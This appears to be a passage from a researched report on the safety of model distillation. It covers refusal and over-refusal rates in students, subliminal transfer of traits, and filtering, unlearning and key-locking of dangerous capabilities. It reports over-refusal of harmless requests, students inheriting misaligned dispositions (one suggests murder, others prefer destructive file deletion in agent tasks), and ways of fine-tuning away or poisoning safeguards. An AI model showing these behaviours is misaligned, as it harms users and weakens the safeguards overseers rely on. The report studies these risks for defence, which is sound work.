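The team then instructed R1 to refuse at once and not to look for other ways of fulfilling the request. Training on the resulting answers brought the 7-billion-weight student's average down to 6.7%. Its reasoning scores hardly changed, but it refused 6.7% of harmless requests instead of 0.8%. The 8-billion-weight Llama student became just as safe, but its average reasoning score fell from 47.2 to 41.9.

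A student can also supply its own refusals. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told each student that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then removed that instruction and trained the student on its own responses. The method assumes that the student can already recognize harm but often answers anyway. The table compares ThinkSafe with other methods on R1's Llama student with 8 billion weights. The harmful-answer figures are averages of three tests.

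| Safety training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7 |
| Refusals with one fixed line of reasoning | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9 |
| R1's safe answers (SafeChain) | 44.4% | 1.6% | 64.1 |
| 1,000 selected answers from a larger teacher (STAR-1) | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5 |
| The student's own refusals (ThinkSafe) | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6 |

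STAR-1 produced the safest student in this comparison, but the ThinkSafe student kept more of its ability and refused fewer harmless requests. Lee and colleagues argue that a teacher's answers do more damage because they differ from what the student would naturally write. In one test, a Qwen student with 1.7 billion weights lost 22.6 points in reasoning after training on safety data from a model of about the same size in another family. So a model that is a good source of refusals for one student may be a bad source for another.

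How often a safety-trained student refuses harmless requests seems to depend heavily on how it is trained. When Lee and colleagues applied STAR-1 to R1's 7-billion-weight student, it refused 2.4% of harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports 36.4% for a STAR-1 version of the same student, on prompts from the same test. Lee and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which limits how much training can change a model, and their version still answered 53% of harmful requests on HarmBench, down from 57%. The other version handled every directly stated harmful request safely. Stronger training probably explains both its safer responses and its extra refusals, although the studies may also have judged refusals differently.

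A student can avoid over-refusal even when its teacher has an extreme form of it. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher altered to refuse almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students became safer without refusing those harmless instructions. The method uses on-policy distillation but applies the teacher's corrections selectively, so the student doesn't have to copy all of the teacher's behaviour.

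### What Kimi K2.5 can and cannot show

Yong and colleagues published a safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in April 2026, two months after Anthropic accused Moonshot of copying Claude. They found that Kimi K2.5 refused fewer hazardous requests than leading Western models did. We would expect this if Anthropic's claim were true, but also if Moonshot had put less effort into refusal training.

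The evaluation compares finished models from different companies. Moonshot chose its own pretraining data, post-training examples and rules about what the model should refuse, and any of these choices could explain the difference. Weak refusals also appear in models outside this dispute. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, avoided attacking its target in only 4% of the phishing conversations.

As with general ability, only Moonshot could isolate the effect of distillation, by training the same base model with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic says Moonshot collected answers mostly on coding and tool use, which would contain few refusals to learn from. Training on them could have weakened the model's existing refusals, as training on the everyday instructions did in Budathoki and colleagues' experiment.

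But a developer can make its student safer with further training. About 1,100 well-chosen examples made R1's students much safer, and that is a tiny amount of data for a company that trains frontier models. If a copied model rarely refuses at release, its developer either chose not to add refusals or added them badly. Anthropic's weaker wording is therefore reasonable as a prediction about companies that copy abilities and do little else. The experiments don't support the stronger wording, which presents missing safeguards as a property of distilled models in general.

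### Refusals in weights that anyone can retrain

A student's refusals offer less protection once its weights are public, regardless of how it acquired those refusals. DeepSeek warns that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's protections. This can happen by accident, when a business adapts the model to its own work, or on purpose.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (*Can Native Safety Travel?*, 2026) tried to make a student's refusals survive accidental damage. Their teacher, SafeLM, had learned safety during pretraining from web pages rewritten by its developers. The developers added context to moderately unsafe pages and turned the worst ones into examples of refusals or articles about the harm involved. The student, SmolLM2, was an ordinary model of the same size (1.7 billion weights). It learned from SafeLM by on-policy distillation on safety-related prompts.

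The student then got standard safety training, as did a second copy of SmolLM2 that had not learned from SafeLM. The team then fine-tuned both on school mathematics. The share of harmful requests answered, averaged over four tests, rose by 5.0 percentage points for SafeLM's student and 11.6 points for the other model. SafeLM's student also kept far more general ability than its teacher, with an average score of 48.2% compared with 27.4%. SafeLM could even improve larger Llama models, so a developer might be able to reuse one expensive safety-trained teacher many times.

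Training on school mathematics is a mild test of whether refusals last, because the data wasn't chosen to remove them. Someone who wants a compliant model can choose data for that purpose and keep training until the model stops refusing. The students in the hazardous chemistry experiments started from open models that no longer refused, so such models already exist. Inherited refusals would at most delay someone who can retrain a model or find one that has already been retrained.

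Refusals are more effective when users don't change the model's weights. Many people use an open model through an app or a company's website, where they can't change the weights, and many others run it as downloaded. Refusals can stop these users from getting harmful instructions on a first attempt, although the jailbreak results show how often a determined user succeeds without retraining. A company that hosts a student can also add its own filters.

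## Can a student inherit traits that its training data do not show?

Some traits pass from a teacher to a student without any visible sign in the training data, unlike refusals, which a developer can find by reading the teacher's answers. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the best-known experiment, a model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists starts to name the owl as its favourite animal. If harmful habits pass in the same way, filtering a teacher's answers won't remove everything a student can pick up from them.

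### Owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can inherit traits its training data do not show, first in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in April 2026. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to prefer owls, had it write number sequences, filtered out any reference to the preference, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite gave the same answer 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the result. Students also picked up preferences when the training data were computer code.

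Cloud's team also checked whether the numbers contained a readable hint of the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes two of these checks. In one, other language models examined the data. In the other, a model received the data in its prompt instead of training on them. Neither method identified the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, so the signal depended on their order as well as on which numbers were common.

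A harmful disposition passed the same way. The team trained a student on numbers from a misaligned teacher, after removing numbers with negative associations. When a user complained about her husband, the student suggested murdering him in his sleep, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. This example doesn't show how often the student gave harmful answers.

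Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher that preferred cats. The student chose cats in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for the student of an unbiased teacher and 3.1% for the original model. The rate was lower when the cat-loving teacher produced other kinds of data, at 63.1% for random gibberish and 34.3% for answers to medical questions. A copier who collects answers on one practical subject may therefore see a weaker effect than the number experiments suggest.

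Students can also acquire a trait close to the teacher's instead of the same one, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026). *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that a preference learned from numbers can affect other parts of a model, in this case how a student represented images.

### Why the same starting weights matter

Cloud's team proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from identical weights. If the teacher changes slightly and the student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, that step can't move the student's weights against the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the outputs are about.

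A model with only two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose its "number score" is 2a + b and its "owl score" is a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights by 0.1, which also raises its number score. The student trains only on the number score. Because a counts twice as much as b in that score, training changes a twice as much as b.

| Model | Weights (a, b) | Number score | Owl score |
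|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 2.00 |
| Teacher after learning to like owls | (1.1, 1.1) | 3.3 | 2.20 |
| Student from the shared start, after training | (1.12, 1.06) | 3.3 | 2.18 |
| Student from another start, before training | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 2.00 |
| The same student, after training | (1.42, 0.46) | 3.3 | 1.88 |

The student that started from the same point as the teacher was not trained on owls, yet its owl score rises by nine tenths as much as the teacher's. The other student matches the teacher's number score equally well, but its owl score falls. Its outputs differed from the teacher's mainly because it started from a different point, so training it to remove that difference taught it nothing about how the teacher had changed.

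For a larger network, call the change in the teacher's weights Δ, and let J record how much each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs change by about JΔ. One step of size η towards those outputs, with squared error as the loss, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is a square times a positive number and so can't be negative. It can be zero. If the number score were a − b, the teacher's training would leave it unchanged, and the student would have nothing to learn from.

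Li and colleagues tested the role of the starting weights on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten digit outputs and some extra outputs. The teacher was trained only on the digit outputs, but this also changed the extra ones. The student trained only on random noise, learning to match the teacher's extra outputs. It then classified real digits with 75.2% accuracy if it had started from the teacher's initial weights, and 9.5%, about the level of guessing, if it had not.

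### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers one small training step near the starting point that the teacher and student share. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee the direction of later steps in a long training run. A teacher that has changed more from that starting point gives a stronger signal at first, but a student may recover a smaller share of the change.

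Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the digit experiment through whole training runs. They compared each training step with the direction that would most improve digit reading. The two agreed slightly on 78% of steps, with an average similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions. The student reached 55.3% accuracy. When they removed the component that helped digit reading from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student still learned to match the extra outputs. Tiny overlaps can evidently accumulate, at least in a small network.

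The theorem assumes that the student takes a training step towards the teacher's outputs themselves, but someone copying a language model usually trains on sampled text after discarding some of it. The theorem also doesn't predict how large the effect will be or explain why a preference for owls should affect numbers at all.

Hadley and Gultepe propose that the link between a preference and particular numbers is an accident of the model's weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. It should have weakened the transfer if the link depended on learned associations, such as cats having nine lives. A student with different weights would lack the same accidental links.

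Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a compatible account of what the student learns. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's hidden representations in a fairly constant direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote the data, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The account also predicts which traits pass: adding the corresponding shift directly didn't produce a preference for four animals, including frogs and giraffes, and students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers either. However, Hadley and Gultepe found no such constant shift in students of instructed teachers, so the account may not apply to every model.

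### When the effect disappears

Cloud's team found that traits transfer mainly when teacher and student are the same model. Blank and colleagues tested this with two unrelated models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, and found no transfer in either direction. The table shows how often Qwen named each animal. Each figure for the students is based on 5,000 answers.

| Animal the OLMo teacher preferred | Qwen before training | Qwen after training on OLMo's numbers |
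|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |

The preferences for all three animals became weaker. This is good evidence against transfer through numbers between these two models, though a test of three animals can't rule it out for every trait or pair of models.

Even when the teacher and student start from identical weights, transfer depends on the training method. Most of these experiments train the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how its weights can change. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead, they found no transfer in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) got the same result in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. With LoRA, they found that a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weak or absent at much lower or higher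 ranks.

This doesn't fit easily with the theorem, which describes plain gradient steps with no such restriction. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, plain steps failed too, and students acquired the trait only with methods such as Adam that adjust the step size for each weight. The theorem can still be correct, because it guarantees only a direction, not a noticeable effect. But it can't by itself explain why the effect is large in one language model and missing in another. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service that Cloud's team used fine-tunes models.

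The effect also depends on the text around a question. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in every example. The student named the wolf in up to 50.4% of answers when that instruction was present, but in at most 13.1% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%. A test that doesn't use the instruction from training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

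Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the target animal almost every time. The difference may be because Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 sequences per animal instead of 10,000 and tuned the training settings for each model. Not finding the effect under one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence that a model is immune to it.

### How much of a weakened refusal passes on

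Tests of safety behaviour matter more than tests of favourite animals, which are harmless. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) tested two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers weakened each teacher's refusals by subtracting the direction linked to refusal from its hidden representations. The altered teachers answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and students that started from the same models trained on those answers. A control student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers.

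The team tested every model on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and calculated

transfer ratio = (student − control student) / (altered teacher − original teacher)

where each term is the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe answer. A ratio of 0 means that nothing passed on, and 1 means that the student became as much less safe as its teacher did.

| Strength of the change | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama ratio | Qwen ratio |
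|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Llama's student stayed almost as safe as before until its teacher answered nearly everything, while Qwen's became less safe more gradually. The ratios at weak settings are unreliable. For example, the Qwen student's rise from 6% to 12% is a difference of six requests and could easily be chance. Llama's highest ratio is also doubtful, because 19% of that teacher's answers to the harmful requests were incoherent.

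The control students rule out ordinary fine-tuning damage as the cause, but they don't show that the student learned specifically from the missing refusal direction. Any change to the teacher might make its answers slightly odd and so damage a student's refusals, and the team didn't test a teacher altered in a random direction. In both pairs, the teacher and student also started from the same weights, so the ratios may not hold for a copier that uses a different base model.

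### Agents that delete files

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher with 8 billion weights to delete files, accounts and records. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks such as reading files. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words like "delete" and "wipe". They trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete something or choose a reversible action.

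Dang and colleagues used two control students, because training on short plans might itself make a model act hastily. The first student's teacher had learned random harmless tasks. The second student's teacher had learned the same tasks as the deletion teacher, but with a reversible action in place of each deletion. The table also covers a second test, in which the agent could investigate before acting and its commands took effect in a simulated system.

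| Model | Destructive first choice, plan only | Destructive first choice, simulated system | Runs in which something was destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student, random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student, deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The rise from 1.2% to 35.5% overstates how much of the habit the student inherited, since harmless training also raised the figure. The result from the simulated system is cleaner. There, the deletion teacher's student was 20 percentage points above the reversible control. Results varied greatly between training runs. In the plan-only test, three runs gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

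Stricter filtering didn't prevent the transfer. A language model checked the filtered plans for any hint of destruction and removed one in 1,200, but students trained on the rest still chose destruction first in 41.8% of tasks. Some of the signal may come from the first filter, which removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', leaving an unusual selection of tasks. This can't fully explain the transfer, which also occurred in larger Qwen models for which the filter kept most plans.

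Dang and colleagues also trained a Qwen student on the Llama teacher's plans. Its destructive first choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5% on average, although one of three runs ended far below the starting level. They report no matching control for this pair, and training on harmless plans alone raised Llama's figure by 6 to 15 points, so the 9-point rise is weak evidence that the habit transferred between model families. In a smaller test, Qwen's preference for a particular file-permission command rose from 0% to 45%. This increase is larger, but the test had only 20 tasks.

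The researchers trained a teacher to destroy things mainly when a trigger phrase appeared, and its students showed no sign of this conditional behaviour. This teacher had learned its habit less strongly than the other teachers had learned theirs, so the result doesn't rule out the transfer of hidden triggers.

### Imprinting between different base models

Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* provides the clearest evidence of transfer between unrelated models. They made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more likely to accept harm to people for a business goal and one less likely. Both versions and the ordinary model answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers and trained three smaller models on them, including IBM's Granite. The table shows how often two of these students avoided the harmful option in new business dilemmas.

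| Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Ordinary teacher | Harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 45.6% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 44.7% | 28.1% |

The pattern was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model, and in that case Granite showed little difference between teachers. So imprinting can occur across model families, but doesn't always.

Part of the signal was in the about 2% of positions in the answers where the two altered teachers would have chosen different next tokens. Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. A gap remained when another model rewrote the answers. Later training on preferred responses made students avoid harm more often, but the harm-accepting teacher's students still avoided it less often than the other teacher's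 students.

These results seem to contradict the finding that traits did not pass between Qwen and OLMo through number sequences. A plausible reason for the difference is that prose explanations contain subtle differences of wording or emphasis that any language model can learn from, while a list of numbers carries a trait only through associations specific to one set of weights. The effect also survived rewriting, which supports this. If so, imprinting is closer to ordinary imitation of an unnoticed style than to the mechanism in the theorem.

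### Traits, habits and abilities

A preference or habit is much easier to pass on than an ability. Llama already knew how to delete a file, and training only made it choose to do so more often. Its general ability barely changed, with its MMLU score falling from 68.4% to 65.7%. Students in Tang and Yen's experiment did get better at science, but they trained on correct science answers, and they learned science about equally well from harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers.

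The digit networks are the exception, since their students learned to read digits from outputs that had nothing to do with digits. But their teacher supplied exact numerical outputs for 60,000 noise images to a network with about 270,000 weights. Someone copying a commercial model gets far less information per weight, usually as sampled text. None of these language-model experiments taught a student a difficult new task through unrelated data. In the hazardous chemistry experiment, the students' gains depended heavily on how closely the answers' subject matched the test's. This evidence gives little reason to expect someone to extract a weapons procedure from a teacher's lists of numbers, though a student could inherit a greater willingness to use knowledge it already has.

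### What publishing a base model could change

Suppose a developer publishes a base model but keeps the assistant built from it private. A copier could train that base model on the assistant's answers, so teacher and student would start from the same weights. The results above suggest that hidden traits would pass more easily to this student than to one built from an unrelated base model. This is an inference, since none of these studies trained a published base model on answers from a separately developed assistant.

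The closest evidence comes from two assistants in the OLMo family, Instruct and Think. Blank and colleagues found that a trait's direction in one model helped predict the other's text when the other had the same trait, even when that text was only number sequences. OLMo's directions made predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. They didn't train one OLMo model on the other's output, so the test shows that the two represent traits similarly but doesn't show that traits pass between them. A commercial assistant may also have moved much further from its base model than a lightly altered teacher has, which could weaken the effect.

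Releasing less than a base model would presumably help a student less. In Li and colleagues' digit network, students acquired the ability through the shared inner layers and performed at chance when only their final output weights were trained. An embedding matrix includes none of the teacher's inner layers. Hidden representations may matter more. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen to match the hidden representations of a teacher that favoured cats. Matching two to five of the 3,584 numbers in each vector was enough to make the copy choose cats 50% to 63% of the time.

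A published base model would also help someone who wanted to plant a trait. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed Cloud's paper for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could give a model a hidden goal and publish useful-looking training data that the model generated. If someone else fine-tuned the same base model on that data, their model might acquire the goal. An attacker can easily build such a model if the base model's weights are public, but not if they are secret.

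For the students discussed earlier, the risk of transfer through accidental links in the weights is probably small. DeepSeek's R1 has a different base model from its Qwen and Llama students, and the companies accused of copying Claude don't have its initial weights. Imprinting through ordinary answers is more plausible in both cases, and it could just as easily make a student more cautious as less cautious.

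## Can a developer release a part or a student without the dangerous capability?

Withholding layers limits who can run a model but doesn't remove its dangerous abilities. Releasing a model that lacks those abilities would be safer. Developers can try to remove hazardous text from the training data, so the model never learns from it. They can also suppress an ability in a finished model and train a new student on that model's outputs, or publish all the weights but store the ability in a form that works only with a secret key.

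*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests the first approach, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests the second, and *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests the third.

| | Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Unlearning, then a new student (Lee and colleagues) | Secret key (El Feghali and colleagues) |
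|---|---|---|---|
| Where the ability remains | Nowhere, if the filter works | In the original model, which the developer keeps | In the released weights, in locked form |
| Largest model tested | 6.9 billion weights | About 2 billion | 650 million |
| Computing cost | Under 1% of training, for running the filter | 60–80% of retraining from scratch | About 5% on top of pretraining |
| Longest attempt to restore the ability | About 10,000 training steps | 500 training steps | 100 passes through 200 short biographies |

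### Removing hazardous text

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without text related to biological threats. To find that text, they had Llama 3.3 70B list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the last 50 billion tokens, the team also tried a less strict filter, in which a small language model trained on labelled examples reviewed the flagged documents. This filter removed 5% of all documents in that stage, compared with 9% with the key terms alone.

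The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the team gave the model each answer separately and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not drop.

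The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, but the models' scores stayed low. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of such training. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its hidden representations of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

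One attack did raise the filtered models' multiple-choice scores. It changed the hidden representations directly, without retraining. Scores didn't rise on the version without visible options, so the models may have become better at guessing without recovering any knowledge.

The fine-tuning was small in absolute terms, using about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining and taking 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more, but they expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. Building the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000, and producing genuinely dangerous material would probably take rarer expertise.

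Filtering also fails if someone puts the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text could also read it without a model's help. This is a good argument when the answer is in a single abstract, but a weaker one for a long technical paper that a novice couldn't follow alone, because a capable model could explain it.

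These models were also much weaker than the ones people worry about. They had no training as assistants and could not work as agents, and the tests covered factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or carry out an attack. Filtering may also leave information in a model that a simple quiz doesn't detect. For example, the DNA model Evo 2's representations still helped to predict properties of viruses that its developers had excluded from the training data.

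### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro can still hack

Moonshot AI tried something similar on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, this time for cyberattacks. It announced the model in October 2026 and has since published the weights. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot AI saw the model's hacking ability rise as post-training continued. The company traced the rise to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks. These changes affected only the stages after pretraining. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the model presumably kept whatever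 K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

It then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

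| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filter | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by 57.2 points without the filter and by 47.7 points with it, so about 83% of the improvement remained. These figures somewhat understate the filter's effect, because a model can fail once or twice in three attempts and still get credit for the task. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% without the filter and 43% with it. Harder tasks might therefore show a wider gap.

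Even so, the released version is much better at hacking than its predecessor, which was already a concern. TechInformed reports that the British and American evaluators judged K3 able to attack small, poorly defended company networks when someone directed it and gave it initial access.

According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that were better at cyberattacks than any existing model. The company's scores are consistent with that aim, since DeepSeek's open model did better on the same test. But K3.1 Pro could meet this modest standard and still be very useful to a criminal.

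The most likely reason for the small effect is that hacking depends on general programming skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program uses memory, write a test and try again when it fails. Programmers do the same when fixing ordinary bugs, so a model learns these skills from the coding tasks that Moonshot kept. The hacking test also supplied the source code and a hint, which reduced the need for specialist knowledge. In biology, by contrast, O'Brien's questions often depend on a specific finding that few documents mention, so a filter that removes those documents also removes the finding.

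Another possible explanation is that the filter missed some security material. Maier notes that Moonshot released no information about its training data. General programming practice also doesn't always help with hacking, since the software-engineering model did poorly in the Cyber-Zero tests. But narrow training may have damaged that model's other abilities, which is less likely for a far larger model trained on hundreds of kinds of task.

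O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text or to go along with harmful requests. They tested another team's models, whose training data had been filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small part of the data, but not for behaviour that needs no such facts. Hacking seems to fall in between, because some attacks depend on obscure facts but many need mostly skill and persistence.

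### Suppressing an ability and training a new student

Filtering has to happen before training. A developer that already has a finished model can try unlearning, which means training the model to stop showing an ability. For example, it can train the model to be highly uncertain about the next word in text on the unwanted subject but to predict normally elsewhere. But unlearning mostly hides the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

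Lee and colleagues began with an experiment that explains why. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two models behaved almost identically. They trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the English model in the same way.

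All three models now responded to Korean as if they had never learned it. But when the team fine-tuned them on Korean text for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than the other two, because its weights still contained much of what it had learned before. The model that started from random weights had received only the outputs, which carried no knowledge of Korean, so it learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did.

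This fits the experiments on subliminal learning, in which hidden traits passed mainly between models that shared starting weights. A student that starts from new weights doesn't inherit the teacher's hidden mechanisms for an ability, and training on the teacher's outputs doesn't recreate them if the teacher no longer expresses that ability.

In practice, a developer has no perfect English-only model to copy, so the team applied three standard unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled each result into a new student. They did the same with arithmetic, keeping addition and subtraction and removing multiplication and division. The students resisted relearning the removed capabilities far better than the unlearned models did, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data.

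How well a student resists relearning the removed capability depends on how well its teacher unlearned it. In arithmetic, the best unlearning method left a teacher that correctly solved 80% of the problems it was meant to retain and 1.3% of those it was meant to forget. With another method, the teacher solved 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again. They computed each new weight as

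new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

and then trained the damaged model to match the undamaged one. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. A larger α destroys more of the hidden ability but takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while a filter has to examine all of it.

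The method did less well on a real model, Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion weights. Lee and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge, again measured by WMDP, after shrinking every weight by a quarter. The model became harder to retrain, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between safety and general knowledge. They attribute this to too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used in pretraining. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much general ability a fully repaired model would keep.

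If a developer already plans to distil a small model, most of the extra work is the unlearning. But the benefit depends on the student's starting point. Lee's best students began with random weights, whereas DeepSeek's students of R1 began as Qwen and Llama models already pretrained on much of the web. Such a student could retain hazardous knowledge from its own pretraining, however well the teacher had unlearned it. To get the full benefit, the developer would have to pretrain the student by distillation or start from a base model pretrained on filtered data.

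Training a student only on harmless answers from an ordinary teacher does not reliably keep out the dangerous capability, since students in the hazardous chemistry experiment got better at hazardous chemistry tasks after training on such answers.

### Locking an ability with a secret key

El Feghali and colleagues want one set of public weights to serve two groups of users. The public runs the model as released, while authorized users have a key that specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the weights to give the model extra abilities. Earlier locks used a password in the prompt, but training on a few examples could make a model behave as if it had received the password.

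The key lists pairs of parts to exchange, which are either attention heads in different layers or single units of the feed-forward blocks. Exchanging parts of an ordinary trained model would ruin it, so the developer has to prepare the model for both arrangements from the start.

During pretraining, the model learns from the same public text in both arrangements. The movable 5% of weights change only in response to errors by the rearranged model, while the other 95% learn from both. The public version can't adjust the movable weights to suit itself, so it learns to rely on the rest. In the second stage, the developer freezes the 95% and trains the movable weights on private data, using the rearranged model. The loss is

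loss = error on the private data + β × change in the public version's predictions

where β sets how strongly training protects the public version. Pretraining in both arrangements would roughly double the cost, but the team found that training the rearranged model at every twentieth step was nearly as good, which is where the 5% comes from. The public version also needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary model.

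The team built models with 180 million and 650 million weights and used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. The larger model learned Spanish from 4 billion tokens, but only its rearranged version improved at the language. It also learned to follow instructions, and the rearranged version won more than 85% of comparisons while the public version won about 15%. The smaller model memorized 400 invented biographies, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. It recalled every fact with the key and none without it.

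The team then tried three attacks on the biographies:

- They fine-tuned the public version on 200 of the biographies and asked about the other 200. It got none of them right after 100 passes through the data, just like a model that had never seen any.
- They applied random parts of the key. Accuracy stayed near zero until they used more than 90% of it.
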